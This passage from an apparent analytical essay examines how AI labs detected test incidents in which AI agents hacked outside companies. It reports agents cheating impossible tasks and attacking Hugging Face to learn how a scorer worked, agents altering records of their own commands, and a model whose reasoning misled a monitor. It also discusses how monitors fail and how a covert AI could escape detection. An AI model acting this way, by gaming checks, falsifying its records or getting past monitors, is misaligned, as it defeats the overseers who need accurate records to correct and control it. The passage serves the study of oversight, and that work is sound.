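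The first two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language, had stronger routine defences, and its automatic security removed a malicious package about an hour after the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded it. By then, 15 computers had installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. The removal limited the harm, but Anthropic still did not learn what its model had done.

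#### Reasoning that persuaded the monitor

Anthropic also checked whether the monitors it uses elsewhere would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One monitor, part of the monitoring described in the company's August risk report, reviews records after the fact. It flagged about half of one model's actions during that model's attack, but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions.

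Removing the reasoning would not always help, because in the third incident the monitor reacted only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate a flag from either, though this would produce more false alarms.

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was trying to evade oversight. The model's reasoning misled the monitor by accident, which suggests that a covert AI could do the same on purpose. Anthropic's newer monitors, designed to block escapes as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. However, Anthropic built them after the break-ins were discovered, so their success is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar break-in.

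The company also changed its view of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, partly because the models had said they believed their targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It also said it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. The July interpretation illustrates the sceptics' worry that people will treat a warning about an AI as an equipment fault.

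Routine oversight at Anthropic has sometimes worked without outside help. In February, the company noticed that a model in training was writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that did not mention one. It took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders, discarded three days of training and changed the tasks responsible. Anthropic acted on an odd but harmless habit, whereas OpenAI had let a test continue after tracing a network intrusion to it. One reason may be that Anthropic was already looking for this kind of cheating.

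#### Meta and Google

It is less clear how Meta and Google found their incidents. Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the contractor Irregular ran the test, as it had in Anthropic's first three cases. Anthropic had told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, which may have led to Meta's discovery. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account.

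Google knew about its incidents in July but disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to Willison (2026). The company said that its model stopped each intrusion after identifying the target as real, and that the incidents did not warrant disclosure because they caused no harm. Google may have found them through routine monitoring or, like Anthropic, through a search.

Google's silence matters when estimating detection rates from public cases, because other companies may also keep quiet about intrusions they catch early and consider harmless.

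The table compares the incidents for which there is enough information to estimate the delay.

| Incident | Who found it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, as seen by Hugging Face | Its routine monitoring | 2 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, as seen by OpenAI | OpenAI, with information from Hugging Face | 9 days |
| First message board at OpenAI | An internal team | 14 days |
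| Anthropic's first three incidents | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to 3 months or more |
| OpenAI agents' probing of Hugging Face in May | An independent researcher | 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Staff assembling records for METR | 7 months |

### Agents that wanted a better score

The agents in these incidents were trying to complete tests, and nobody has found evidence of a long-term plan to take power. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the largest case. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the second message board by 13 July, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

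As in the fraud data, the large number of agents involved did not seem to make detection easier. They worked together for five days, and during that time no alert led OpenAI to stop them.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to generate the secret answers that would prove success. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents spent nearly all their effort on making their success look legitimate to the scorer.

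As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents feared, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. This partly supports the optimists, since merely expecting oversight used up a great deal of the agents' effort. But the agents still cheated, and their attempts to get around the check led them to attack another company. A contest model in which oversight only reduces the AI's useful effort would leave out this effect.

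#### Altered records

The agents also tried to change the records of their own actions. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found clear evidence that an agent had run a different command from the one it appeared to run. All the examples it found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

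The disagreement matters because a company can re-examine old activity only if its records are accurate. Anthropic found its incidents months later by searching records that the models had not altered. If a covert AI could falsify its transcript from the start, later searches could miss it even if auditors knew exactly what to look for.

The agents tried to deceive the automatic scorer, but neither OpenAI nor METR found much sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers. The agents were open about their plans in their chain of thought, so OpenAI can plausibly say that monitoring it would have caught them. The same monitoring would be much less likely to catch an AI that kept its plans out of its reasoning.

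#### What METR could not check

The account of who noticed what in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI, whose staff failed to stop the agents. METR's investigation does not confirm that account. Almost all the evidence METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later, after OpenAI's first three signals, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned changes.

METR also had so much material that it had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable", and its data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though METR says the text notes any removal important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

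#### Louder than a covert AI, but in a harder setting

Both sides of the debate can cite this record. The defenders' effort was never zero. OpenAI's tools raised alerts three times, and its staff blocked one of the agents' routes to the internet. Hugging Face ended the attack on its servers without knowing who was responsible. Anyone who modelled either company's effort as zero would have wrongly predicted no resistance from it.

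But in OpenAI's case, the resistance achieved little until people understood what was happening. OpenAI let the agents continue after the June alert, and they got around the July repair in less than two days. Anthropic's standing oversight found none of the company's four incidents. For these companies, a small value of b fits the evidence better than one based on their security budgets.

The incidents could still be a poor guide to how well oversight works during ordinary tasks. An AI that is out of control is probably hardest to recognise in hacking tests, because the agents are told to behave like intruders and the usual safeguards are off. A server agent that started scanning the network would be doing so without such instructions, and its company's normal monitoring would be running.

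Against a patient AI, though, I think the error runs mostly in the other direction.

OpenAI's agents drew attention by scanning the network, crashing a shared service and writing openly about their plans. The server agent's disguised backups would have produced none of those signals. Its position most resembles Anthropic's fourth incident, in which a model worked alone and broke nothing that anyone at the company used. That incident went unnoticed for about seven months, although the model wasn't trying to hide.
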